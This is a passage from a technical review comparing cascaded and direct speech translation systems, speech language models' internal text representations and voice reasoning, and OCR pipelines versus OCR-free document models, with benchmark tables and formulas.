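### Twenty-two systems on the same recordings

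The most thorough recent comparison is Hearing to Translate, a test suite by Papi and colleagues with 16 benchmarks, 13 language pairs and nine conditions, such as noise and accented speech. They tested four direct models (Whisper, SeamlessM4T, Canary and OWSM) and 12 cascades, made by using each of those four as a recognizer in front of each of three language models (Aya, Gemma 3 and Tower+). The other six systems were speech language models, which are large language models that take audio as input without a separate transcription step. All had fewer than 32 billion parameters.

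Most of the scores come from xCOMET, a neural network trained to predict how human judges would rate a translation. The version used here needs no reference translation, and it gives the worst possible score to output in the wrong language. The table shows some of the results on clean speech, scored out of 100. FLEURS and CoVoST2 contain sentences read aloud, and Europarl-ST contains speeches from the European Parliament.

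| System | FLEURS, from English | FLEURS, into English | CoVoST2, from English | CoVoST2, into English | Europarl-ST, from English | Europarl-ST, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T (direct) | 88.6 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 83.9 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| Whisper + Aya (cascade) | 93.2 | 92.6 | 84.5 | 82.5 | 91.4 | 86.3 |
| SeamlessM4T + Aya (cascade) | 93.2 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 85.4 | 91.0 | 87.4 |
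| Phi-4-Multimodal (speech language model) | 71.0 | 88.1 | 61.0 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Voxtral (speech language model) | 94.7 | 91.8 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 91.4 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni (speech language model) | 94.4 | 93.5 | 87.7 | 85.2 | 91.8 | 87.4 |

Papi and colleagues conclude that cascades are the most reliable choice overall. The cascades all do fairly well, while the speech language models vary enormously. The best speech language models match or slightly outperform the best cascades.

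SeamlessM4T appears in the table both as a direct model and as a recognizer. Using it only to transcribe, with Aya translating the transcripts, raised the score on all six tests, including by nearly 14 points on speeches translated from English. That gain is better evidence of Aya's translation ability than of any benefit from transcribing first, because Aya is a much larger language model.

A fairer test uses the same language model on both sides. Papi and colleagues fed the output of each of the four recognizers to Qwen3, the text model that Qwen3-Omni builds on. Qwen3-Omni beat the best of these cascades on five of seven clean-speech scores, by 0.1 to 1.4 points, and lost on the other two by 0.5 and 0.6. The match is not exact, because Qwen3-Omni has had extra training to connect speech to the language model, but the cascade's lead on clean speech disappears when both sides use nearly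 the same translator.

People gave similar ratings to the leading systems of each kind. Five native speakers scored translations for eight language pairs, 60 items each. On average, the Canary and Aya cascade got 81.7 out of 100, Voxtral 80.4 and SeamlessM4T 78.3. The ranking varied a lot between pairs, and SeamlessM4T was clearly best from English to Spanish. Voxtral made ten omissions and the cascade made six, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

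The order changes more under difficult conditions.

Background voices lowered every system's score by at least 38%. Five of the six speech language models held up at least as well as the cascades and direct models. When Papi and colleagues inspected the output, they found that the recognizers often made up text in noisy passages. The language model that received their transcripts had no access to the audio, so it propagated the invented text or made it worse.

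**Disfluency.** For this condition, software inserted repetitions and interjections into audiobook recordings. The most robust systems were the speech language models Voxtral and DeSTA2 and the cascades with Whisper. SeamlessM4T, OWSM and Phi-4-Multimodal lost between 43% and 75% of their scores. Qwen2-Audio lost about twice as large a share of its score as DeSTA2 and five times as large a share as Voxtral, although all three process sound with the same component, taken from Whisper. How designers connect that component to the language model evidently affects robustness to disfluency.

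On code-switched speech that mixed Mandarin and English, Voxtral scored 79.1, Whisper with Aya 78.8 and Whisper alone 69.7. On a second benchmark with other language mixtures, they scored 91.9, 90.2 and 76.0 respectively.

On entire talks, the scores of DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio fell by more than 90%, while those of cascades with OWSM or Canary barely fell. A transcript is far more compact than the audio, and text models are trained on many long documents. Voxtral also did well; it processes the audio in chunks but joins the results before they reach the language model.

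When Whisper translated speech directly, its scores were 4.6% lower for Chinese regional dialects than for standard Mandarin. In cascades that used Whisper as the recognizer, the drop was around 40%. Transcribing dialect speech into a standard written form may lose information that direct translation keeps. The smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that Whisper translates dialects well, since a system that does poorly on both dialects and Mandarin can also show a small drop.

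For emotional speech, cascades were more stable than every other system except Qwen3-Omni. This may still be consistent with the earlier evidence that transcripts lose information about delivery. xCOMET scores a translation against written text, so conveying the speaker's emphasis correctly would raise a system's score little, if at all. *Speech is More Than Words* used pairs of recordings designed to detect whether a system conveys this emphasis.

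One kind of error had very little to do with the recognizer. Many languages require a translator to choose between a male and a female word for "developer" or "hairdresser", and the WinoST benchmark tests this with sentences that make clear which is right. The score is the percentage by which a system does worse for women than for men. With Aya as the text model, it was between 17.7 and 19.0 whichever of the four recognizers came first. With Gemma 3 it was between 25.2 and 26.5, and with Tower+ it was about −4, a slight advantage for women. A better recognizer would not help, because the clue is in the words of the sentence, so the transcript normally contains it and the text model fails to use it.

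Neither approach was clearly faster. Running two models in sequence should make a cascade slow, and the cascade with Aya took roughly 30 times as long as the direct models. Qwen3-Omni was about as slow as that cascade, and Voxtral was much faster than both.

### How much recognition errors still cost

Charles University's IWSLT 2025 paper includes an oracle test from English to German. The system scored 38.46 BLEU with recognized speech and 39.84 with correct transcripts, so removing every recognition error gained 1.38 points, or 3.6%. The gain was 79% for the Spanish telephone calls of 2019. Better recognizers must explain a good part of the difference, and easier recordings probably explain some of it.

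This result covers only one system and one language pair, and Hearing to Translate contains a counterexample to the idea that little error propagation is left to fix. On a benchmark of 30-to-50-second YouTube clips with background noise, Whisper followed by Aya scored 66.2, while SeamlessM4T followed by Aya scored 36.6. Both systems used the same language model, so the gap of about 30 points comes from the choice of recognizer.

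An average of 1.38 BLEU points can also hide serious mistakes. BLEU counts a patient's name like any other word, so a few garbled names in an hour of speech would barely change the score. The figure is also not an upper limit on what a system with access to the voice might gain.

### Repairing the interface

Several fixes keep the cascade but change what passes between its stages. They address different faults, and most of the reported gains are one or two BLEU points.

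*Several candidates.* Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, proposed a way for chains of text-processing tools to avoid committing to a single best output at each stage. The first tool picks an output at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. The next tool takes that output as its input and picks at random in the same way, and so on to the end of the chain. After many runs, the system returns the most frequent final answer. In symbols, with $y^{(i)}$ for the answer from run $i$ of $n$,

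$$P(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[y^{(i)} = y\right],$$

which estimates the sum over all intermediate results without listing them.

In the earlier example with three transcripts, where translation B had a probability of 0.60, B would win a majority of 100 runs about 97% of the time. Finkel, Manning and Ng reported useful gains in finding who did what to whom in a sentence and in deciding whether one text follows from another. Counting votes is harder for translation, because two runs seldom produce the same sentence. A system can instead choose the translation most similar to the others.

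Recognizers can also pass the translation model a lattice, a graph in which alternative transcripts share the words they have in common. If ten words in a sentence each have two possible readings, the lattice needs 20 branches to represent 1,024 transcripts. The translation model must then accept a graph as input, and off-the-shelf models do not.

In *When End-to-End is Overkill*, always picking the candidate with the fewest word errors gained 3.1 BLEU points, but a real system would probably gain less.

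As described earlier, training on noisy transcripts gained 1.81 points for Vietnamese and nothing measurable for English and German. It can lower the score on clean transcripts, so it is a poor choice if the recognizer is already very good.

*Speech features alongside text.* Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *When End-to-End is Overkill* that the main problem is how speech recognition separates similar sounds. Two recordings can sound nearly identical but produce unrelated words, as with the Vietnamese *ít* and *ích*. A translation model that receives only the text has no information about how close the alternatives were. They therefore give it several candidate transcripts, along with vectors from a speech model trained on unlabelled audio. The vectors help the translation model choose between the candidate words.

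In principle, this also reduces information loss, because the vectors can carry stress and tone. But the translation model must learn from recordings paired with translations, which an ordinary cascade does not need.

*Tight integration.* In *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation*, Bahar and colleagues (2020) keep both complete models and replace the hard choice of each word with a weighted mixture. Suppose the recognizer gives word $w$ the probability $p(w)$. The system sharpens these probabilities,

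$$\tilde{p}(w) = \frac{p(w)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{w'} p(w')^{\gamma}},$$

and passes on the average of the words' vectors, weighted by $\tilde{p}$. With $\gamma = 1$ the probabilities stay as they are, and as $\gamma$ grows the mixture approaches an ordinary one-word decision. If three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then $\gamma = 2$ turns them into about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Everything in this step varies smoothly, so errors in the translation can adjust the recognizer during training, and the system still produces a readable transcript.

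Bahar and colleagues report gains of up to 1.8 BLEU points over ordinary cascades on four tasks. *Does Joint Training Really Help Cascaded Speech Translation?* found no significant gain once both stages had received further training on suitable data. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra training rather than from connecting the stages.

In the 2019 experiments, the attention-passing model with cross connections scored 4.25 points above the cascade, a larger gain than any of these. However, the cascade was a weak baseline, with a recognizer that made a great many errors.

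### Is it the design or the data?

Cascades can learn from far more data, which could also explain their lead even if transcripts are not a good interface. IWSLT's basic 2026 condition permits about ten collections of translated text but only two of English speech paired with translations, one of which covers only German. In 2019, according to Sperber and colleagues, the largest collections of translated speech had about 200 hours, compared with 2,000 for transcribed speech.

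Their experiments separate the effect of data from the effect of design better than the campaigns do. When both models had the same data, the direct model outscored the cascade only with all 139,000 sentences. With 35,000 it scored 14.91 to the cascade's 16.84, and with 14,000 neither worked properly (6.08 and 6.59).

A second experiment kept all the transcripts and text translations and removed only recordings paired with translations, which is closer to the usual situation. The cascade doesn't use those pairs, so its score stayed at about 32.5. The direct model roughly matched it with 69,000 pairs but fell to 23.36 with 35,000, more than nine points behind. The direct model was trained on all the cascade's data plus the remaining pairs, but could not make good use of it.

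The direct model's design limits how much it gains from additional data. Sperber and colleagues trained it to transcribe speech and translate text as side tasks, but only about half of the parameters used for each side task are also used for the main task, compared with all of them in the two-stage models. When they added 61 million sentence pairs from film subtitles, the cascade gained 2.13 points and the basic two-stage model 2.55, while the direct model gained 1.15. The data and design explanations therefore partly overlap, because translated speech is scarce and a text interface lets a system benefit from the data that is plentiful.

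If the main problem is a scarcity of translated speech, more of it should help direct models catch up. To test this, Pareras and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs*, machine-translated the transcripts of a speech collection into six European languages. They then trained language models with audio input on growing amounts of this data, either to translate directly or to write a transcript first. Direct translation improved more steadily as the data grew, and they suggest it may become the better method once larger collections exist.

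The results for Qwen3-Omni fit this account. A speech language model starts from a text model that can already translate, so it needs much less translated speech than the direct models of 2019. It matches or beats cascades that use the same text model. Papi and colleagues also observe that models trained on speech from early on, such as Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, tend to outperform models where speech was added only late in training.

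In the experiment by Pareras and colleagues, however, every machine-made training translation came from a transcript, so none could reflect anything that only the voice conveys. A direct model trained on such data learns to do what a cascade does without writing the transcript down. More such data may well close the gap in ordinary translation quality, but the German teachers would still need recordings that someone had listened to and translated.

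## Speech language models and the transcript inside them

Speech language models such as Qwen3-Omni can match cascades without writing an intermediate transcript. Several researchers have asked whether such models convert speech into something like text internally, which would make them cascades with a hidden interface.

The most direct test is Billa's February 2026 study. It compares four speech language models (Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) with cascades that pass transcripts from the Whisper recognizer to a text model.

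### When a transcript is enough

Whether a hidden transcript would matter depends on the task's acoustic surplus. With $A$ for the audio, $T$ for the recognizer's transcript and $Y$ for the right answer, the surplus can also be written as the information that the audio adds for someone who already has the transcript:

$$I(A;Y) - I(T;Y) = I(A;Y \mid T).$$

The two sides are equal because $T$ depends only on $A$. Suppose people say "Great, another meeting" sincerely half the time and sarcastically the other half, and their voices always reveal which they mean. The transcript then provides 0 bits of information about sarcasm and the audio provides 1 bit, so the surplus is 1 bit.

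Billa calls a task "text-sufficient" if it has almost no surplus and "text-insufficient" otherwise. The text-sufficient tasks cover news topics, positive or negative sentiment, and commonsense questions. The text-insufficient tasks cover emotions in dialogue from *Friends* and sarcasm in television shows. Billa assigned the tasks by judgement and did not measure the surplus. To support the grouping, Billa reports that two cascades, one with a large recognizer and one with a small one, nearly always agreed on the text-sufficient tasks. This is good evidence that recognition errors matter little on those tasks, but it can't show that the voice adds no information, because neither cascade's language model receives the audio.

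The hypothesis is that on text-sufficient tasks, a speech language model and a cascade with the same text model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. The formula alone doesn't imply this. Zero surplus means that an ideal system would not need the audio, but two imperfect systems could still make quite different mistakes, so shared mistakes are informative.

### The same wrong answers

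Billa paired Whisper with the text model inside each openly available speech language model: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal. A different text model would add disagreements of its own. Gemini's text model is not available separately, so Gemini has no matched cascade.

The agreement scores quoted earlier are values of Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

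where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two systems give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With four equally common topics, chance agreement is 25%, so two systems that agree on 95% of items have a kappa of $(0.95 - 0.25)/0.75 \approx 0.93$.

Ultravox and its matched cascade reached that kappa on news topics. On sentiment they reached 0.75, close to the 0.78 for commonsense questions. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. In 81% of these cases the transcription was correct, so the error came from the language model, which for instance classified a story about iTunes as business instead of technology. Other shared errors began with the audio. For example, both systems misrecognized "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York City instead of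 Toronto.

Qwen2-Audio diverges more from its matched cascade. Kappa between the two ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on text-sufficient tasks but was only 0.05 on sarcasm. Qwen2-Audio takes its audio component from Whisper, the cascade's recognizer, so sharing that component is not enough to produce agreement. On sarcasm, a two-way choice, the model was right only 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so its disagreement with the cascade is weak evidence that it uses the speaker's tone.

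Access to the voice brought little benefit even where it should have helped. On the *Friends* dialogue, the strongest cascade identified 51.8% of emotions from the words alone, while the three open speech models identified between 30.2% and 43.6%. Gemini did better than the cascade on sarcasm, with 68.1% to 60.0%, but the two systems use different language models.

Billa also added recordings of many people talking at once. Gemini led the strongest cascade by 2.0 points on clean sentiment recordings but trailed it by 5.6 points when the background voices were as loud as the speaker. The cascade lost at most 4.2 points on any text-sufficient task at that noise level. But Hearing to Translate found most speech language models at least as robust to background voices as cascades. The tasks may explain the difference, since a system can often pick the right topic from a garbled transcript but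 cannot translate words missing from it.

### Reading the layers

Systems can behave similarly while processing their input differently, so Billa examined how Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio process audio internally. Both models pass the audio through a stack of layers, each of which turns one sequence of vectors into another.

A probe is a small linear model trained to predict some property from the vectors in one layer. If it succeeds, the layer contains that property in an easily accessible form. Probes recovered loudness well from every layer tested. Pitch was harder to recover, and the share of its variation that the probe explained fell with depth, from 63% to 48% in Qwen2-Audio and from 37% to 31% in Ultravox. Another probe was trained to transcribe the speech. In Ultravox it recovered 3% of characters at the first layer and 20% at the last, which suggests that the language model itself gradually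 builds a representation of the text. In Qwen2-Audio it recovered about 50% from the start, and less in the final layers. The same probe recovered only 26% from the last layer of the encoder in Whisper, a speech recognizer, so a linear probe evidently misses much of what the vectors contain.

The logit lens, which requires no extra training, applies a language model's final step to an earlier layer. That step converts a vector into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. In Ultravox, almost none of the resulting tokens matched the true transcript until about layer 16, but 34% did by layer 31. One passage came out as "the House of Commons in July" when the speaker had mentioned the House of Commons on 27 April 1992.

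Billa then gave this recovered text to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B to test whether it contained enough information to answer the questions. On news topics the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94. On sentiment the kappa was only 0.14, and on commonsense questions the copy got 33.1% right while Ultravox got 66.9%. A few keywords are enough to identify a topic, but a single "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. Ultravox must therefore have information that the logit lens doesn't recover.

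Speech language models can form a hidden transcript even without being trained to transcribe. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studied models trained to continue sequences that switch between speech and text mid-sentence. In one model with 28 layers, the logit lens showed mostly speech codes in the first two layers, mostly text from there to layer 25, and speech codes again at the end. The correct word was among the ten most likely tokens at some point in the middle of the network for 62% of words in synthetic speech and 72% in natural speech. This criterion is generous because it counts a match at any layer and any moment of the word, but unrelated words of similar frequency scored far lower.

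The hidden words often form as the speaker talks. "Kingdom" first appears as "king", and "Pakistan" as "pack". Some words stay wrong, as when "lime" ends up as "line". A word can also appear in the model's middle layers before anyone has said it, as "London" does after "The capital of the United Kingdom is". The effect was strong only in models that both started from a trained text model and learned from mixed sequences. The mixed sequences rely on transcripts, so these models had indirect help. Sternberg and colleagues note that they found readable text but did not prove that the model uses it.

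### Erasing the text

Testing whether a model uses its hidden text requires changing that text. Billa used LEACE, a method that finds the directions in a layer's vectors that a linear model could use to predict a label, and removes them while changing the vectors as little as possible. For the main text erasure, the label was the first word of the recording. The table shows Ultravox's accuracy, in percent, after each kind of erasure.

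| Information erased | Directions removed | News topic | Sentiment | Commonsense | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 40.8 |
| First word | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Letters in order | 49 | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 | 3.1 |
| Letter counts | 48 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 3.1 |
| Loudness and pitch | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.7 |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 18.9 |

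Removing the text directions destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random directions did far less damage on the topic and sentiment tasks. Qwen2-Audio showed the same contrast. Billa concludes that the text representations are necessary for the models' answers.

However, a score of 0% on sentiment means that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Sentiment has only two possible answers, so a model that could no longer understand the recording but still answered would be right about half the time. Billa applied the erasure at nine layers on every pass through the model, including the passes that write the answer, and a language model presumably needs its text directions to write anything. The experiment therefore shows that the models depend on text-related directions somewhere, as any language model would, but it doesn't isolate a hidden transcript of the speech.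 A more precise test would erase text only at the audio positions and leave the written instructions and the answer alone.

The random control is also weaker than it looks, because it matches the number of directions but not how much the model relies on them. It still cut commonsense accuracy by 12 points and more than halved the emotion score.

Erasing two directions, for loudness and pitch, lowered sentiment accuracy by nearly 16 points, although tone should hardly matter for that task. Billa suspects an artefact of the synthetic voices used for all the text-sufficient tasks. On natural speech, the same erasure lowered Ultravox's scores by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm, which is consistent with the model retaining information about the voice but making little use of it. Probes and LEACE also detect only linear patterns, and Billa examined only two models internally, each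 with about 8 billion parameters, which is small by late 2026 standards. The agreement between Ultravox and its cascade is the firmest finding because it does not rely on these internal methods.

### A stage that nobody can read directly

If these models do contain a transcript, it is harder to inspect than the transcript in a cascade. A person can read exactly the words that a cascade's language model receives. Reading the hidden text in Ultravox requires the model's weights and a tool such as the logit lens, and the tool may show only part of what the model uses.

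Asking a speech language model for a transcript does not reliably show how much of a recording it has taken in. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (Ugan, Züfle and colleagues, 2026), which describes an IWSLT 2026 entry, compares the speech language model Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade that used a closely related text model. Before any further training, the word error rate on long recordings was 5.88% for the cascade and 53.40% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Yet Qwen2.5-Omni did better at answering questions about the recordings and summarizing them, so it must have taken in much more than its written transcripts suggest.

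An interface made entirely of words can carry information that a transcript leaves out. In *Is Text All You Need?*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns each short stretch of sound into an average of 16 token vectors from a language model's own vocabulary. They trained it on transcription, emotion recognition and reasoning, without telling it which tokens to choose. It transcribed clear speech with 3.98% word error and identified emotions with 84.3% accuracy, so the mixture of tokens carried the speaker's tone as well as the words. Names of emotions, such as "angry" or "sad", appeared in only 0.08% of the sets of 16, and the most common tokens were unrelated fragments of words. A simple classifier could still identify the emotion 63.3% of the time from token frequencies alone.

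### Understanding speech less well than text

Many speech language models lose a lot of accuracy when a question is spoken instead of written. A model that simply worked as a cascade internally should lose little, because speech recognizers now make few errors. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, compared each speech language model's accuracy on spoken questions with the original text model's accuracy on the same questions in writing. Averaged over six tests, Qwen2-Audio scored 17.8 points lower and Qwen2.5-Omni 5.0 points lower, while cascades with Whisper lost only 2.2 to 2.5 points.

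They trace the gap to two causes. Let $Q$ be the original text model's probabilities for the next token and $P$ those of the speech language model made from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Then

$$\text{forgetting} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{text})\big),$$

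$$\text{misalignment} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{speech})\big).$$

Forgetting means training on speech has damaged the model's handling of text. Misalignment means the model responds differently to the same words depending on whether it reads or hears them. Across the models that Cuervo and colleagues trained, misalignment accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in scores on spoken questions, and forgetting explained little more. Misalignment grew with longer ordinary training on audiobooks and conversations.

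One remedy is to train the speech language model to reproduce the text model's predictions from the transcript, with a small amount of synthetic speech on neglected subjects. This reduced the average gap to 4.6 points for a model with 3 billion parameters. The method trains the model to respond to speech as it would to a transcript, which makes it behave like a cascade. Because the text model acting as teacher receives only the transcript, this method does not reward the student for using tone.

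A speech language model can form text-like vectors in its middle layers and still reason differently than it does from text. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni the same questions in speech and in writing. The two sets of vectors became similar in the middle layers, but in the last six layers the model's preference for the right answer often differed between speech and text. On a set of reasoning problems, the model scored 72.7% from text and 59.9% from speech, while a cascade with the same language model scored 67.4%. On a broad knowledge test, however, direct speech scored higher than the cascade, 70.2% to 59.2%. Recognition errors were too rare to explain a gap that large, but transcription may have garbled the layout of the multiple-choice options.

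Most of the gap on the reasoning problems came from one type of puzzle, in which the solver must follow a chain of statements about who is telling the truth. Qwen2.5-Omni solved 89.6% of these puzzles when they were written and 52.0% when they were spoken, which is close to guessing. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy on the spoken puzzles rose by 16.4 points for a Qwen model and 24.4 points for Phi-4 when the models listed the entities in each puzzle before solving it. The list amounts to a partial transcript, and writing it out helped even though the models had already processed the same words.

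### Reasoning in a live conversation

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VERA, a benchmark of 2,931 spoken questions adapted from difficult text benchmarks. On competition mathematics, OpenAI's text model GPT-5 scored 74.8% and its voice model GPT-realtime scored 6.1%. Averaged over five subjects, the best text model scored 54.0% and the best voice model 11.3%. Lin and colleagues suspect that voice models do worse because they have to start talking quickly and can't take back what they have said, whereas a model can revise a written draft.

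The comparison can't rule out a simpler explanation, that GPT-5 is a much stronger model, and Lin and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of voice. The older GPT-4o, working entirely in text, scored only 10.4% on the same mathematics, so most of the 68.7-point gap could come from the choice of language model.

They also built a cascade in which a recognizer passed the question to GPT-5 and a second language model turned GPT-5's reasoning into speech. It scored 59.1% on mathematics, far above any other voice system, but took 10.5 seconds to start responding. On questions about long documents it scored 0.2%, while GPT-5 alone scored 80.8%. Those questions required exact wording, and the second language model, which was added to make the answers sound natural, made nearly all of them wrong by paraphrasing.

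Voice models have since improved greatly on easier reasoning problems. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced a spoken version of questions from Big Bench Hard, an established set of reasoning problems. The best voice models now score above 99% on Big Bench Audio, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. Scores can still depend on how much a model reasons. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6% and took 2.33 seconds to produce audio at its high reasoning setting, compared with 71.8% and 1.12 seconds at its minimal setting. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes ways to hide such delays, such as reasoning while the user is still speaking or while the first part of the answer plays. The Big Bench Audio scores show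 that voice models can solve some reasoning problems, but the benchmark is much easier than competition mathematics.

Longer tasks remained harder, at least in early 2026. *τ-Voice* (2026) reports that voice agents kept only 30–45% of the best text model's performance under realistic conditions, with noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking. Most of the loss appeared even with clean audio.

One response has been to divide the work into stages again. According to a note in Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of the leaderboard, the voice model GPT-Live-1 handles the conversation in the τ-Voice 2.0 test but is instructed to leave task reasoning and tool use to a separate model.

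### Hearing the tone and acting on the words

The main argument for giving a model the audio is that the model can detect how someone speaks. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested this with the LISTEN benchmark. In one part, actors read neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. Five models identified the emotion in 16.5% to 34.9% of recordings, and they often answered "neutral", as the words alone would suggest. Giving Qwen2.5-Omni the written sentence along with the recording lowered its score from 34.0% to 19.8%.

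On sarcastic speech, none of the five models did better from audio than a system that always gave the most common answer. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, they scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, where random guessing would score 12.5%. A preference for words can't explain those low scores, so some of the failures in LISTEN may come from poor recognition of emotion instead.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, distinguished between the two explanations in four newer commercial systems: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five runs. In another, a bank customer authorized an $8,400 transfer in a frightened voice, and the systems approved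 it in 19 of 20 runs. They also signed up every volunteer who agreed in a mocking tone.

Three of the four systems could recognise the emotion when asked about it directly. Bartelds and colleagues played them the caller's opening words and asked whether the person sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. The three usually answered correctly, and one of them, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, was right every time. The voices were synthetic and each scenario had few runs, but human listeners heard the intended emotion in every recording, and the systems' behaviour was almost completely uniform.

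The cause therefore differs from the information loss in a cascade, even though the result looks the same. These systems have the information but fail to act on it, so changing their instructions can sometimes help. When Bartelds and colleagues told the systems not to rely on the words alone if the voice signalled distress or coercion, the systems referred the frightened customer's transfer to bank staff in 15 of 20 runs. However, they also no longer approved 4 of 20 calm transfers. A similar instruction barely helped the crying caller. The systems mentioned the distress more often but still ended the call in 19 of 20 runs.

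## Reading documents: separate recognition stages or one vision model

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into characters, much as speech recognition turns a recording into words. Unlike most recordings, a page does not present its words in a single sequence. A system also has to identify the page's columns, tables and captions and decide in what order to read them, so a cascade has more steps at which errors can occur.

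### The classical pipeline and its errors

*OmniDocBench* (2025) describes the traditional design as a chain of separate tools for layout analysis, OCR, formula and table recognition, and reading order. A language model can then answer questions using the text the chain produces.

Layout analysis divides the page into regions and labels each one as text, table, formula or figure. A wrong label can remove content altogether. The supplement to *OmniDocBench* reports that MinerU, a pipeline tool, mislabeled handwritten notes as figures and so recognized very little of their text.

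The system also has to put the regions in order. Suppose a medicine leaflet has two columns of two lines each. The left column reads "Adults should take / two tablets a day" and the right column reads "Children should take / half a tablet a day". A system that reads straight across the page gets "Adults should take Children should take two tablets a day half a tablet a day". It has recognized every word correctly, but the text now seems to recommend two tablets a day for children.

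Recognition tools read the contents of each region. A text recognizer might turn 1,250 into 1,350, and a formula recognizer might turn $x^2$ into $x_2$. If a table recognizer misses an empty cell, every value to its right shifts one column left, under the wrong heading.

The language model at the end of the pipeline can make mistakes even when the OCR gets every character right. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a contract with some words struck through. The OCR output had no strikethrough, so the deleted words looked like ordinary text, and the language model attributed the apparent gibberish to "drafting errors". A more accurate character recognizer would not help, because the error comes from information loss.

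### Donut reads the page without OCR

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021) introduced Donut in *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer*. The network takes an image of a page and directly outputs the information a user wants, such as the name and price of each item on a receipt. They first trained it to transcribe all the text on 11 million scanned pages and 2 million synthetic ones, then trained it further on each task. The table compares Donut with LayoutLMv2, a leading model of the time that relied on a separate OCR engine. Scores are out of 100, and times are per page.

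| Task | Donut | OCR + LayoutLMv2 | Donut, seconds | OCR + LayoutLMv2, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the type of document | 95.30 | 95.25 | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| Extracting data from receipts | 90.9 | 82.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Extracting data from train tickets | 98.7 | 90.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Answering questions (DocVQA) | 67.5 | 78.1 | 0.78 | 1.61 |

Donut was faster on all four tasks and clearly better at extracting data, but its lead in identifying document types was only 20 of 40,000 test images. It was much worse at answering questions, partly because it missed tiny text on large pages. Its accuracy rose quickly with image resolution, but so did the amount of computation it needed.

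Donut scored 72.1 on the handwritten documents in DocVQA, compared with 67.3 for a larger LayoutLMv2 with extra training data, which scored 86.7 on DocVQA as a whole. Handwriting is hard for OCR engines, and Kim and colleagues also found that the pipelines' accuracy and speed varied greatly with the choice of engine.

Donut still depended on OCR during training, because a commercial OCR engine produced the text labels for its 11 million scans. It could therefore learn that engine's mistakes, just as direct speech translation models can learn a translation system's mistakes when they train on machine-translated transcripts.

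### Why it helps to cut up the page

Donut's difficulty with small print points to a practical advantage of stages. Recent two-step systems keep a separate layout step but replace the collection of recognition tools with one vision-language model, which takes images and writes text. *MinerU2.5* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model for both steps. It first finds the regions on a copy of the page shrunk to 1036 × 1036 pixels, then reads each region from a full-resolution crop of the original image. *PaddleOCR-VL* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate layout model and a vision-language model with 0.9 billion parameters for recognition.

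Cropping saves computation because a vision model of this kind compares every small square of an image with every other. Doubling the number of squares therefore quadruples the comparisons. With squares of 28 × 28 pixels, an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 11,100 squares, which means about 123 million comparisons. The shrunken copy has 1,369 squares and needs 1.9 million. If the useful regions cover half the page and the system cuts them into ten equal crops, each crop has about 555 squares, and the ten together need

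$$10 \times 555^2 \approx 3.1 \text{ million}.$$

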